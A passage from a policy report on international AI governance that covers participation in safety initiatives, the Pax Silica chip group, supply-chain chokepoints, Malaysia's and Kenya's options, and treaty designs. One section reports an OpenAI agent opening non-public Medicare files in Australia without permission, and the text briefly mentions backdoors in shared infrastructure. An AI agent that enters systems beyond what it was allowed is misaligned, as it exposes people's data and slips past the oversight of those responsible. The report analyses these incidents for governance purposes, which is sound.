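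Even so, the accord may matter more to safety than a declaration with 91 endorsements. Chesterman argues that states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure and companies, but that a few private firms make many of the most important choices about frontier AI, including what to build, which safeguards to add and when to release it. Those firms were present when the accord was signed, but no foreign government was. If a government such as Indonesia's or Australia's wants to read an auditor's findings, it will probably have to ask the company for them.

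### The UN's count

The best-known figures on participation come from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Its researchers took seven international initiatives and counted how many each UN member had joined:

- the OECD AI Principles (2019)
- the G20 AI Principles (2019)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022–2024)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
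- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial statement (2024)

Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Of the other 68, 44 had joined only one or two.

The 118 countries that had joined none include 48 of the 54 in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe. Every country in the group for Western Europe and similar states had joined at least one.

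The figure of seven is weaker evidence than it looks. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have taken part in every initiative counted. Brookings' *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint* also argues that it makes sense for G7 members to have led, since AI has advanced most in those countries. That is a fair point, but it does not explain why 118 countries took part in none. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed at Bletchley without being leading AI powers, so the organisers could have invited more countries like them.

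The count also leaves out the UN's own texts, which are among the most widely supported: two General Assembly resolutions from 2024 and the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Some later accounts don't mention that the count is partial. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) refers to "all the current significant global AI governance initiatives", although the UN described its seven as a sample.

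The count also leaves out regional work, such as the continental AI strategy that the African Union adopted in July 2024. Every African member of the UN belongs to the African Union, so counting the strategy would have removed all 48 African countries from the 118. It would not have given them more influence over developers, because the strategy is non-binding guidance for African governments. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, point out that the strategy covers environmental harm and threats to African values, which the EU's risk categories treat differently or leave out. Their main complaint still stands, that frameworks such as the OECD principles and the EU's AI Act are spreading even though most of the Global South did not help write them.

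Another weakness is that the count weights very different kinds of participation equally. Endorsing a page of principles counts as one, the same as helping to draft a treaty that will bind those who ratify it.

Since 2024, the Global Partnership on AI has merged its work with the OECD's, and the Council of Europe has opened its treaty for signature, but the New Delhi Declaration would change the count most. The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* lists the EU and a UN agricultural fund among the endorsers. If these are the only two organisations, 89 countries have now endorsed the declaration. Only 75 countries had joined any of the seven earlier initiatives (193 − 118), so at least 14 of the 89 must be among the 118 that had joined none. Nepal and Tanzania are two of them. A new count would therefore show more countries taking part, but those whose only initiative is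 the declaration would have gained a voluntary commitment and no access to a model.

### Pax Silica

Governments discuss the supply chain for AI chips in a different group, Pax Silica. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) describes it as an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its founding declaration in December 2025. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories.

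Some of the most important suppliers signed the Pax Silica declaration late or have not signed it. The Netherlands, home of ASML, attended the first summit but did not sign then, according to The Korea Times (2025). It signed in June 2026, as did Germany and the EU. Focus Taiwan (2026) calls Taiwan a "non-signatory participant". Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts Taiwan as part of the group and notes that critics consider the group unfocused and centred on the United States, and find it odd that Canada and Mexico are left out.

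Pax Silica's three main texts do not require anyone to test models or report incidents. The *Pax Silica Declaration* comes closest by calling "trustworthy systems" essential to security and prosperity, but it does not say what makes a system trustworthy or who should check that it is. The rest is about investment, reliable suppliers and unfair trade. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2025), describes the declaration as non-binding, so a safety clause in it would have been only a statement of intent.

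The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which 35 countries signed in June 2026, calls for a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale" AI. It presents testing as something companies should be free to do rather than as an obligation to others.

In November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the seven founders plus India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text, which commits them to protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. It mentions misuse of a technology only as a risk to the participants' economic and national security. A US statement published with it proposes five working groups, including one on the "security and resilience" of AI, whose members could choose to take up model testing or incident reports. The Netherlands, Germany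 and Taiwan have suppliers that are hard to replace, but they did not sign this declaration and may have less say in what the groups do.

### Do countries with chokepoints have seats?

The next table shows which bodies the main holders of chokepoints belong to. "Through the EU" means that the European Commission, not the national government, holds the seat.

| Place | What it supplies | Bletchley Declaration | Testing network | UN Global Dialogue | US–China dialogue | Pax Silica |
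|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Accelerator designs, design software | Signed | Member | Member | Member | Founder |
| Taiwan | Advanced fabrication and packaging | No | No | No | No | Takes part, has not signed |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Signed | Through the EU | Member | No | Signed June 2026 |
| Germany | Mirrors for EUV machines | Signed | Through the EU | Member | No | Signed June 2026 |
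| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Signed | Member | Member | No | Founder |
| Japan | Wafers, coatings, packaging film | Signed | Member | Member | No | Founder |
| China | Gallium, rare earths | Signed | No | Member | Member | No |

Taiwan has the most obvious chokepoint in the supply chain but no seat in any of the safety bodies, mainly because it is not a UN member and few governments recognise it as a state. Australia, Canada, France, Kenya, Singapore and Britain all belong to the testing network, though none of them has the leading firm at any step of the supply chain. A testing institute and good relations with the founders seem to have mattered more for membership than strength in chips.

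Most of the other holders do have seats, but they have not used their chokepoints there. The Dutch and Japanese limits on machine sales, China's mineral controls and Taiwan's brief restrictions on South Africa all had aims other than AI safety, and none of these governments asked for a safety test in return for supplies.

Weak bargaining power may be one reason. *Pax Silica*, from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, argues that Europe gets less out of ASML's position than it could because it has no coherent industrial policy for semiconductors. To use that position as leverage, the Dutch government would also have to threaten ASML's own customers, and ASML depends on American parts.

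The division of work between ministries, with trade officials dealing with chips and technology officials with safety, probably explains part of why Pax Silica doesn't cover safety. It doesn't explain Singapore's case, because the digital ministry that handles AI policy there sent its permanent secretary to the group's first summit. A simpler explanation is that the governments in the group wanted investment and secure supplies, and nobody asked for anything else. Almost every chokepoint outside China belongs to a government that takes part in Pax Silica, so these governments already have a place to agree on a safety condition for advanced chips if they ever want one.

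Using chokepoints against rivals could also make safety talks harder. In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argue that export controls leave less room for cooperation and make countries less willing to take part in AI governance. They do not measure this effect, and China has also used export controls. The dialogue of September 2026 is some evidence against their argument, since the United States and China agreed to it while American chip controls were still in force. But the two governments might have started earlier, or agreed on more, without the dispute over chips.

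China has proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which would give countries another place to be consulted. How much they could participate would depend on its voting rules.

### The Medicare files

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September.

Australia is among the best represented of the countries that don't control a supply-chain chokepoint. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, belongs to the network of testing institutes and helped to found Pax Silica. None of these commitments obliged OpenAI to tell Australia anything. Australia is also not part of the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September.

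The San Francisco Declaration, which Australia signed in November, would be little help in a similar case. It treats the unauthorised exposure of data from critical infrastructure as a serious harm, but defines that infrastructure as the systems underpinning AI supply chains, which probably don't include a health insurance portal. The declaration also does not require anyone to report an exposure to the government concerned.

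Australian privacy law has a similar gap. It generally makes the organisation that holds personal information responsible for reporting a serious data breach. For a government portal, that organisation is a government agency, which can report only the breaches it knows about. When an outside AI agent gains access to the portal, the agent's developer may be the first, and sometimes the only, party to know.

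A buyer country could put this duty into its contracts with AI companies. The simplest clause would require a company to give notice within a fixed time whenever one of its agents enters a system in that country without permission. EU data protection law, which gives organisations 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the regulator, would be a reasonable model. But the 72 hours start only when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, so a company that did not check on its agents could comply and still report an incident months after it happened. The contract would therefore also have to require the company to log what its agents do on outside systems and review those logs.

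The wording would have to cover more than the chatbot the government is paying for. A developer may also run agents for training or testing that no customer has ordered, and those agents can open files in a country where they have no users. The government could also ask for logs after an incident, to see which files the agent had opened, and for any findings by the external auditor under the White House accord on the company's control of its agents.

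OpenAI could refuse, since Australia is a small part of its market. But providing notice and logs would be a small burden, and a refusal would be awkward to explain so soon after the Medicare case. A demand to test models before release would be harder to win because it could delay a product worldwide. Australia would have a better chance if other members of the testing network put the same clause in their contracts. Prompt notice could have let the responsible agency look for other intruders weeks earlier, though it would not have kept the agent out of the Medicare portal.

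## Routes to influence for countries without advanced chipmaking

Most governments will never have a company like TSMC or ASML to bargain with. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argue that some of them could still affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe, and give India, Singapore and Brazil as examples. They are concerned about AI systems that would outperform the best humans at demanding tasks, make plans, and pursue goals at odds with human values. They argue that these countries have influence because they can host compute, supply human feedback for training, adapt open models, and influence multilateral bodies.

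### The four grounds three years later

In 2023 India's AIRAWAT supercomputer ranked 75th in the world, and Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data centres in the country. Abungu and colleagues expected developers to do some of their training in countries like India, because training does not have to happen near users and many governments offer incentives to attract investment. Chinese companies have since rented large numbers of chips in South-East Asia, which supports the prediction. American developers have had less reason to train abroad, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Abungu and colleagues also thought India was unlikely to lose access to the best chips. About a year later the AI Diffusion Rule capped India's imports of them, though the cap was never enforced.

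Abungu and colleagues want host governments to make operators report large training runs, check their customers' identities and accept random inspections. They concede that American regulation would probably matter more for American companies.

Supplying workers for human feedback gives countries a weaker source of influence. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers to the same prompt. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then use its scores to train the first. Workers in Kenya, Uganda and India have done some of this work. Sama, a contractor for OpenAI, reportedly hired Kenyan labellers for $13 to $16 a day. Abungu and colleagues suggest that higher minimum wages, psychological support and taxes would raise the cost of building powerful AI, but admit that the leading companies might pay the extra cost.

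If data labellers threatened to withhold their work, AI companies would almost certainly raise their pay. Doubling the wages of 10,000 labellers on $15 a day would cost about $37.5 million a year (10,000 × $15 × 250 days), or 0.1% of the capital cost of the Colossus 2 data centre. Companies can also move the work. In March 2024 Remotasks, a labelling platform owned by the American company Scale AI, abruptly stopped operating in Kenya. Developers now do much of their reinforcement learning with programs that check answers automatically, so labellers have less work to withhold. Better pay and support would still help the workers.

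Adapting open models has become more important. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune it, or train it further for a new purpose, often on very little hardware. Vicuna, an early chatbot built from Meta's LLaMA with 70,000 shared ChatGPT conversations, scored 92 per cent of ChatGPT's quality when GPT-4 was the judge, but more targeted tests showed that such models copied ChatGPT's style better than its knowledge. Open models have since improved greatly, so anyone adapting one starts from a stronger base. AI Singapore, a national programme, has built models for South-East Asian languages on open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba.

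Abungu and colleagues propose requiring developers who fine-tune the most advanced models to assess the risks, report them to a government agency, and get approval before releasing the riskiest models. India or Singapore could enforce this against a company with an office and a reputation to protect, but a criminal could download the same weights and ignore the rule.

The last route is diplomacy. At the Paris climate talks in 2015, India led developing countries in insisting that rich ones do more. The resulting agreement calls on developed countries to lead with absolute cuts in emissions and only encourages developing countries to move towards them. India had leverage because it was the world's third-largest emitter, so an agreement without it would have achieved much less. Few developing countries have a comparable position in frontier AI. Since 2023 they have gained more say in international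 bodies, but not in any that can impose binding rules on AI developers.

Diplomatic influence could also make AI less safe. Abungu and colleagues warn that if governments come to see highly capable AI as essential for development, they may support weaker international rules and relax their own. The New Delhi summit's emphasis on growth and access to AI is a small sign of this, although governments can want both access to AI and safety testing.

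### Seven routes and their costs

Some practical routes follow from these grounds, and others from a country's place in the supply chain. The country counts in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | Main cost | Who can use it | Possible gain for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on data centres | Investment may go elsewhere | A few dozen countries | Knowledge of who trains what; notice of incidents |
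| Minerals | Lost sales; buyers look for substitutes | A handful with a large share of one mineral | Almost none |
| Packaging and testing chips | Factories, training and subsidies | Perhaps ten | A place to record chips' serial numbers |
| Shared compute | Hundreds of millions of dollars | Groups with money and spare electricity | Machines for testing open models; conditions on users |
| Joint purchasing | Slow negotiations; less choice | Nearly all | Access to test results; incident notices |
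| Domestic testing capacity | About $10 million a year | Most, alone or in groups | Evidence of how models behave locally |
| Voting together | Diplomats' time; compromises | All UN members | Common rules, where a body can make them |

Singapore has shown that a host country can set conditions on data centres. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, then invited companies to compete for limited capacity by meeting strict efficiency standards. In July 2023 it divided 80 megawatts among four bidders, including Microsoft. Many other companies built across the border in Johor, Malaysia. If a government demanded safety reports, some companies might similarly accept the terms while others moved to a neighbour that asked for less.

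Mineral producers can raise their income by restricting exports, but have little prospect of influencing AI. The Democratic Republic of Congo suspended cobalt exports in February 2025 and replaced the suspension with quotas in October. The price of cobalt more than doubled, but chipmakers use so little of it that they could pay the higher price.

Packaging gives a country skilled workers and some power to disrupt production. Malaysia does about 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging and testing. When Covid-19 closed plants there in 2021, carmakers including Ford had to stop some production lines. But most packaging of AI accelerators happens in Taiwan, so Malaysia could not disrupt their production in the same way. In March 2025 Malaysia agreed to pay the British chip designer Arm $250 million over ten years for designs and training. The deal may help Malaysian firms earn more from each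 chip, but it includes no terms on how AI is used.

India has tried shared compute on a national scale. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) puts the budget of India's AI mission at about $1.25 billion. By late 2025, the mission offered researchers and start-ups some 38,000 accelerators at subsidised prices. That is less than a tenth of the number at Colossus 2, but enough to test any open model. The government could also require large users to report their training runs, as Abungu and colleagues suggest for state supercomputers.

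The nearest precedent for joint purchasing is vaccines. In March 2021 an African Union trust agreed to buy 220 million doses from Johnson & Johnson, far more than most members could have ordered alone. Monthly shipments began that August, when most adults in Britain and the United States had already been vaccinated. Buying together got African countries a contract but not early delivery. Buyers of AI chips would face the same problem as long as memory makers have sold their output years ahead. They might do better to buy access to models, which are not scarce in the same way, and ask for test results as part of the deal.

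Testing capacity is cheap by comparison. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average budget of the new AI safety institutes at $10 million, with a few dozen staff each. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, with less than 0.5 per cent going to oversight. Even that share, at most $21 million, could run an average institute for two years.

Countries voting together have changed binding rules before. In 2001 African governments, with Brazil, India and others, asked for talks on how drug patents affected public health. That November members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could let other companies make patented medicines without the patent owner's consent. A 2003 decision let countries with no drug factories import such medicines, but it required so much paperwork that for many years only Rwanda used it. The campaign succeeded partly because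 India and Brazil could make the medicines themselves, whereas countries voting for access to frontier models would have no such substitute.

### What Malaysia could require

Malaysia leads South-East Asia in operating AI data centres, but it now needs American licences for many of the chips in new ones. It does well on the location level of the three-level test of compute sovereignty, and poorly on the other two, owners and chip vendors. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that 55 of 117 approved data-centre projects were operating by November. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

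Malaysia's government has so far asked little of data centre operators. They do not need a licence to import AI chips and do not have to disclose their end users. Since July 2025 companies have needed a permit to move American AI chips out of or through the country, but The Sun's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* quotes an investment bank's view that the rule has "zero impact" on data centres there. Nvidia has been stricter than the government, requiring its cloud partners to provide some information about customers and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services.

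Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Regulators cannot tell how many AI chips a site has from its electricity use alone. The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026) reports that the disclosure rules will cover only chips under US export controls and that the government expects to introduce a data-centre bill in 2027. The trade ministry did not yet have details of operators' Chinese customers. Many operators may not have them either, because they provide only space, power and cooling to tenants who bring their own chips.

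The planned rules would help Washington find its chips but would tell Malaysia little about what people do with them. The amount of computing involved could be large. Suppose that a tenth of the capacity serving China, or 70 megawatts, runs H100s. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server, that is roughly 47,000 chips. If they manage 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak for 100 days:

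47,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations

That would exceed the 10²⁶ operations at which the United States once required developers to report a training run. The chips would all have to serve a single customer and be in one place or at sites linked by very fast connections. But the calculation shows that a Malaysian reporting rule could cover training runs large enough to matter.

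Malaysia could use the bill to make operators name every customer that uses more than a set amount of compute, whatever the make of chip. It could also require reports of training runs above 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold, and of any break-in to another system by an AI agent running in Malaysia. Operators who only rent out space could put the same duties in their leases. Malaysia has authority over its own territory, so it needs no US permission for any of this.

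Insisting on safety tests would be harder. A Chinese developer with few other places to rent chips might agree to one, but the new American rule will probably drive away many of these customers. Analysts expect the industry to shift towards Google, Amazon, Microsoft and other American companies, which can qualify for an exemption from the licence requirement. Malaysia's second finance minister told Bloomberg that the large cloud companies there are mostly Western and use the sites mainly for their own internal capacity. Such companies could train a frontier model elsewhere, so they would probably accept a reporting duty but not a test that delayed a release.

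Malaysia has a lot of investment to protect. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* puts data-centre investment since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. The Straits Times reported that data centres and cloud services made up RM123.5 billion ($30 billion) of the investment approved in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of the total. Companies have not spent all of that money, and much of what they spend goes on imported equipment, so the Malaysian economy would lose less than these totals. CIMB's worst case is a loss of 0.19 percentage points of growth, or roughly RM4 billion in an economy of about RM2 trillion.

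A reporting duty should cost far less than that. The main risk is that tenants would move to Thailand or Indonesia, where they would need the same American licences but would not have to file Malaysian reports. Investors are already cautious. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) quotes a property consultant in Johor who says that they have not fled but have become "more selective". Malaysia's best protection is that it has secured electricity for 12.3 gigawatts of planned data centres, and few other places can offer so much power quickly.

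Unwillingness may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Malaysia's trade minister told reporters that the country does not make the chips, so operators who want them must follow American rules. Bernama reported that he also asked the United States to tell Malaysia which companies intend to bring chips in. Malaysia could get this information itself by requiring a licence to import the chips.

### What Kenya's seat has brought

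Kenya has far less compute, but it is the only African member of the international network of testing institutes. It joined without a dedicated institute of its own, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025).

Membership has given Kenya some practical experience. In 2025 it took part in a joint exercise, led by Singapore, that tested two open models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. The testers found that the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and that automated grading still needed human checks. Kenya helped produce evidence that English-only testing would have missed. But both models were already public, and neither developer had to change anything in response.

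Evidence of AI safety work inside Kenya is limited. Segun and colleagues cite an index that looked for government policies, government actions and work by other organisations on AI safety and reliability. It found at least one of these in only 11 of 41 African countries, and all three only in Kenya. Yet the Kenyan policy that Segun and colleagues describe is a digital plan that calls for more research and a future AI strategy. The index's data end in November 2023, so it doesn't cover anything African governments have done since.

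Segun and colleagues think a shortage of computing power makes it difficult for African groups to test frontier models. They cite an estimate that Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers. The shortage matters less for some tests. Researchers in Nairobi, for example, can send thousands of Kiswahili questions to a commercial model over the internet and pay for the answers. But they need their own or rented machines to find out whether someone could strip the safeguards from an open model.

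To build on Kenya's membership, Segun and colleagues propose a five-point plan for the continent:

1. Base AI policy on human rights, especially those of the people most at risk of harm.
2. Set up an African AI safety institute.
3. Teach the public about AI and its risks.
4. Build an early-warning system for fake content and manipulation, with tests in at least 25 African languages.
5. Hold an annual African Union forum on AI safety and security, with an initial mandate of at least ten years.

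The language tests would probably bring influence soonest. If a model refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Hausa, African researchers would have evidence of an obvious fault for its developer to fix. The forum could eventually matter more, because its jobs would include negotiating with technology companies for all 55 African Union members. It would need to offer companies something in return, such as common rules across a large market.

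The plan gives no budget for the institute. If it cost the average of $10 million a year, an equal split among the African Union's members would come to about $180,000 each. Raising that money would be easier than agreeing on where to put the institute and who should run it. Kenya has an immediate use for such an institute because its next election is due in August 2027. Segun and colleagues report that altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories during the country's 2022 election.

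### When there is nobody to hold to account

A country outside the network may be unable to get answers even about systems its own government uses. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found fewer than twenty published, independent audits of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and South-East Asia over ten years, including some looser assessments. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

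One audit shows what an outsider can find. A Latin American government used a model with 280 variables to score 3.9 million children for risk. The model's advertised performance was 0.94 out of 1 for ranking children who were later separated from their families above those who were not. At the alert threshold, it flagged only 73 per cent of the separated children. About 3 in every 1,000 children were separated, so across all 3.9 million it would have missed more than 3,000 (3,900,000 × 0.003 × 0.27 ≈ 3,200). The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

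Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that supply chains make accountability even harder. A model's documentation may be in one country, its training system in another and the people it affects in a third, so each company can say that someone else is responsible. They conclude that a country that hosts no compute, holds no documentation and makes up a small part of the provider's market may be unable to hold anyone effectively to account.

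They do not measure how often this happens, and their own example suggests an exception. An academic centre on another continent helped develop the child-welfare model, but a national ministry was responsible for it and could have published the audit or stopped using the scores. When a government buys a system, that government can be held to account. The argument is more convincing for a foreign chatbot that citizens use directly.

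The study is a working draft, and its publisher, Eticas, carries out audits, so it would benefit if more organisations had to pay for them. The study's searches could also have missed some audits, but even twice the number counted would be very few for regions with most of the world's people.

Countries with little bargaining power could also gain influence through development funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard estimate that donors spend $350 million to $600 million a year on AI for development. About a dozen institutions provide most of this money. Their main recommendation is that these funders refuse to pay for a system unless its operator allows an independent audit and publishes the result. A small country could ask for that condition in its next loan agreement. The condition would improve scrutiny of welfare and health systems much more than of frontier models, which rarely depend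 on development money.

### Influence over investment or over models

Minerals and packaging give countries bargaining power over investment but not over frontier models. The other routes also give them little power over American models trained in the United States. Malaysia, for example, cannot delay such a model by refusing a building permit in Johor.

The objection is weaker when a developer depends on foreign data centres, as some Chinese companies have. The host country can then demand information about a training run while it is happening. It keeps this influence only while the developer has no better alternative, and American licensing could end it by preventing the developer from using those data centres.

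Governments can also act when a company offers a finished model to their citizens. In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after people used it to make sexualised images of real women and children. Both restored access within about a month, after the company had added restrictions. Regulators in Britain, the EU and elsewhere were pressing for changes at the same time, so the restrictions can't be attributed to the two blocks alone. But neither government needed a chip factory or a place on an international body to block the service. They could decide what Grok was allowed to do in their countries, but not how xAI trained the model or when it released the next one.

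## The case for including more countries, and how an agreement could do it

One government can block a chatbot, but a rule on how developers train and test frontier models would need support from several governments. How many it needs, and how much say each should have, depends on the rule's purpose.

### Four arguments for inclusion

The table sets out four arguments for bringing in more countries. Only some of them are reasons to give a country a vote.

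| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Havens | Developers can train models in any country with enough chips and power. If one such country has no rule, developers can go there to avoid it. | An agreement has to include every country that could host a large training run. |
| Exposure | AI can seriously harm people in countries that do not build it. People should have a say in decisions that expose them to serious harm. | Countries that do not build frontier models should have a say in how others build them. |
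| Knowledge | People notice harms in their own languages and institutions that outsiders miss. An agreement can prevent only the harms its drafters know about. | A wider membership would help an agreement cover more harms. |
| Workarounds | Countries that a rule shuts out have a reason to find other ways to get chips and models. If enough of them succeed, the rule stops working. | It is safer to include them before they do. |

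*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) calls a country that undercuts others' safety rules a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven. How many countries could become one depends on how much computing the rules allow. Exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would take about 290,000 H100 chips, and few countries could house that many. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a limit of 10²⁴ operations, to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. About 290 H100s could exceed that limit in the same time. At the paper's price of $500,000 for 16 chips, they would cost about $9 million, so a company in almost any country could do it.

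The number of possible havens also grows as training becomes more efficient. At the threefold yearly gain that Scher and colleagues cite, a training run that needs 290,000 chips would need only about 11,000 three years later (290,000 / 27).

Chinese companies rent chips abroad, which shows that large customers will use offshore hardware, though these companies went abroad to get chips, not to avoid a safety test. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. On these rough figures, the two could begin without other countries but would soon need them to join. Suppliers could refuse to sell chips to countries that stayed out, so possible hosts would have to join or go without. That supports binding them to the rule, but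 it doesn't show that they need a vote on it.

The exposure argument is a better reason for a vote. Its factual premise is well supported, since an AI agent has already opened Medicare files in Australia, which has no frontier developer. The moral premise is more disputed. Most large decisions affect people abroad, and no government could give all of them a vote. The premise is easier to defend if it covers only severe harm that a country cannot protect itself against. Even then, a government might not represent the people most at risk, and a right to be consulted might be enough. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone. If they are right, every country has an equal stake. Yet their draft leaves the main decisions to the United States and China, because a smaller group can act faster.

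There is good evidence that different countries look for different harms. Okolo and Raji link the African Union strategy's concern with environmental harm to mining pollution in Congo and oil spills in Nigeria. The strategy also covers unemployment and unequal access to AI. But a limit on training runs would do nothing about electronic waste or lost jobs. Local knowledge matters more for testing standards than for such a limit, as the Kiswahili tests showed. Consultation could supply much of that knowledge, although the people writing the standards could ignore it.

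The evidence on workarounds is more mixed. Gomes (2026) argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting access moves AI use to places where nobody can supervise it. Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, points to a smuggling network that shipped at least $160 million of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. He also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had evidence that staff were using banned AI tools. The smuggling is relevant, but the survey is about employees and is weak evidence of what governments would do.

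Few of the countries a rule might exclude could make their own chips. They could download open models or buy chips from Huawei, though its output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. Including a country may not stop it from developing its own technology. France built its own nuclear weapons while it was an American ally, and China set up its first chip fund eight years before the 2022 export controls. Inclusion would probably do most for countries that want reliable access to AI and have no strategic reason to make everything themselves.

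### Three arguments against

Countries that cannot build frontier models still matter to an agreement, because they make equipment that developers need, host their data centres or suffer the incidents. An agreement on reporting break-ins by AI agents, for example, needs the country where the break-in happened, because its technicians have the evidence. Opponents of a large agreement are largely right today that more members would not bring more developers under a high limit on training, since few countries can build frontier models. Belfield thinks international rules could concentrate on the five to ten largest companies, and nearly all of these may be American or Chinese.

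Large bodies are also slow. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, began work in 1957 but had no model agreement for its inspections until the early 1970s. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, recalls that governments at the UN's Summit of the Future in 2024 had "no appetite and even less money" for an ambitious institution. He thinks major changes in global institutions need a crisis. A declaration that 91 countries and organisations can support may also contain very little of substance.

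The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, shows that a treaty can start small, grow and keep making decisions. About two dozen countries signed it at first, and every UN member has since joined. Members restricted trade in the harmful chemicals with non-members and later set up a fund to help poorer countries replace them. They can tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries, so no single member has a veto. The comparison makes an AI agreement look a little easier than it would be, because chemical companies had substitutes to sell, while a developer that accepts a limit on training has nothing equivalent.

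The most serious objection is that wider access could spread dangerous capabilities. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, also make models more useful. Tests for knowledge of weapons can expose state secrets, and a partner could hide a backdoor in shared infrastructure. A country could also take the chips or model weights shared with it and then leave the agreement.

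Governments can reduce these risks by giving countries a say without giving them access to sensitive material. A country can vote on a testing standard without seeing the test questions about nerve agents. It can also use a powerful model that runs on someone else's servers. The operator can stop the service if the country breaks the rules, but nobody can recall copied weights. Governments can also share selectively. Bucknall and colleagues describe how the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

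### Four designs

The supplier-group design comes from *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). Gomes proposes making it easier to export chips with built-in safety features. Scher and colleagues propose a US–China agreement that other countries would join. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh want a UN-centred system, which could take several forms.

| | Supplier group | Conditional exports | US–China agreement | UN-centred system |
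|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | United States and allies first; open to most states that accept the duties | Countries that export chips and countries that buy them | United States and China first; all others invited | All UN members |
| Duties | Regulate frontier models, share benefits, keep chips from outsiders | Use chips that record large training runs and check in regularly | Ban training above 10²⁴ operations and restrict some research | Voluntary under a resolution; binding under a treaty, for those that ratify it |
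| Benefits | Cheaper access to models, computing power, training or cash | Easier exports; funded pilot projects | Continued use of existing AI; access to chips | Training and funding, if members pay for them |
| Verification | Inspections, peer review, members' own intelligence | Signed records from chips, regional bodies, inspections | Inspectors at data centres, intelligence, whistleblowers | A new agency, if a treaty creates one |
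| Way out | Expulsion, with loss of chips and software | Suspension in stages; rules expire unless members renew them | Limits end when AI is safe enough; countries outside get no chips | Withdrawal on the treaty's terms |

O'Keefe's supplier group would have the most immediate leverage. He estimates that the United States and its democratic allies contribute over 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. A central organisation would publish safety standards, and each member would write them into its own law. Experts from the organisation would inspect members, and members would review one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, already do. If tests found that a model had no dangerous capabilities, each country could regulate the model as it liked.

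O'Keefe wants recipient countries to help design the benefits from the beginning. They could choose subsidised use of frontier models, help adapting models to local needs, or money. This could attract a country like Kenya, which would gain little from chips it has no data centre to house. But the scheme depends on governments regulating their own companies in good faith, and O'Keefe admits they may be lenient with national champions. He also thinks that if China built an independent chip industry, the group would be much weaker unless it let China in.

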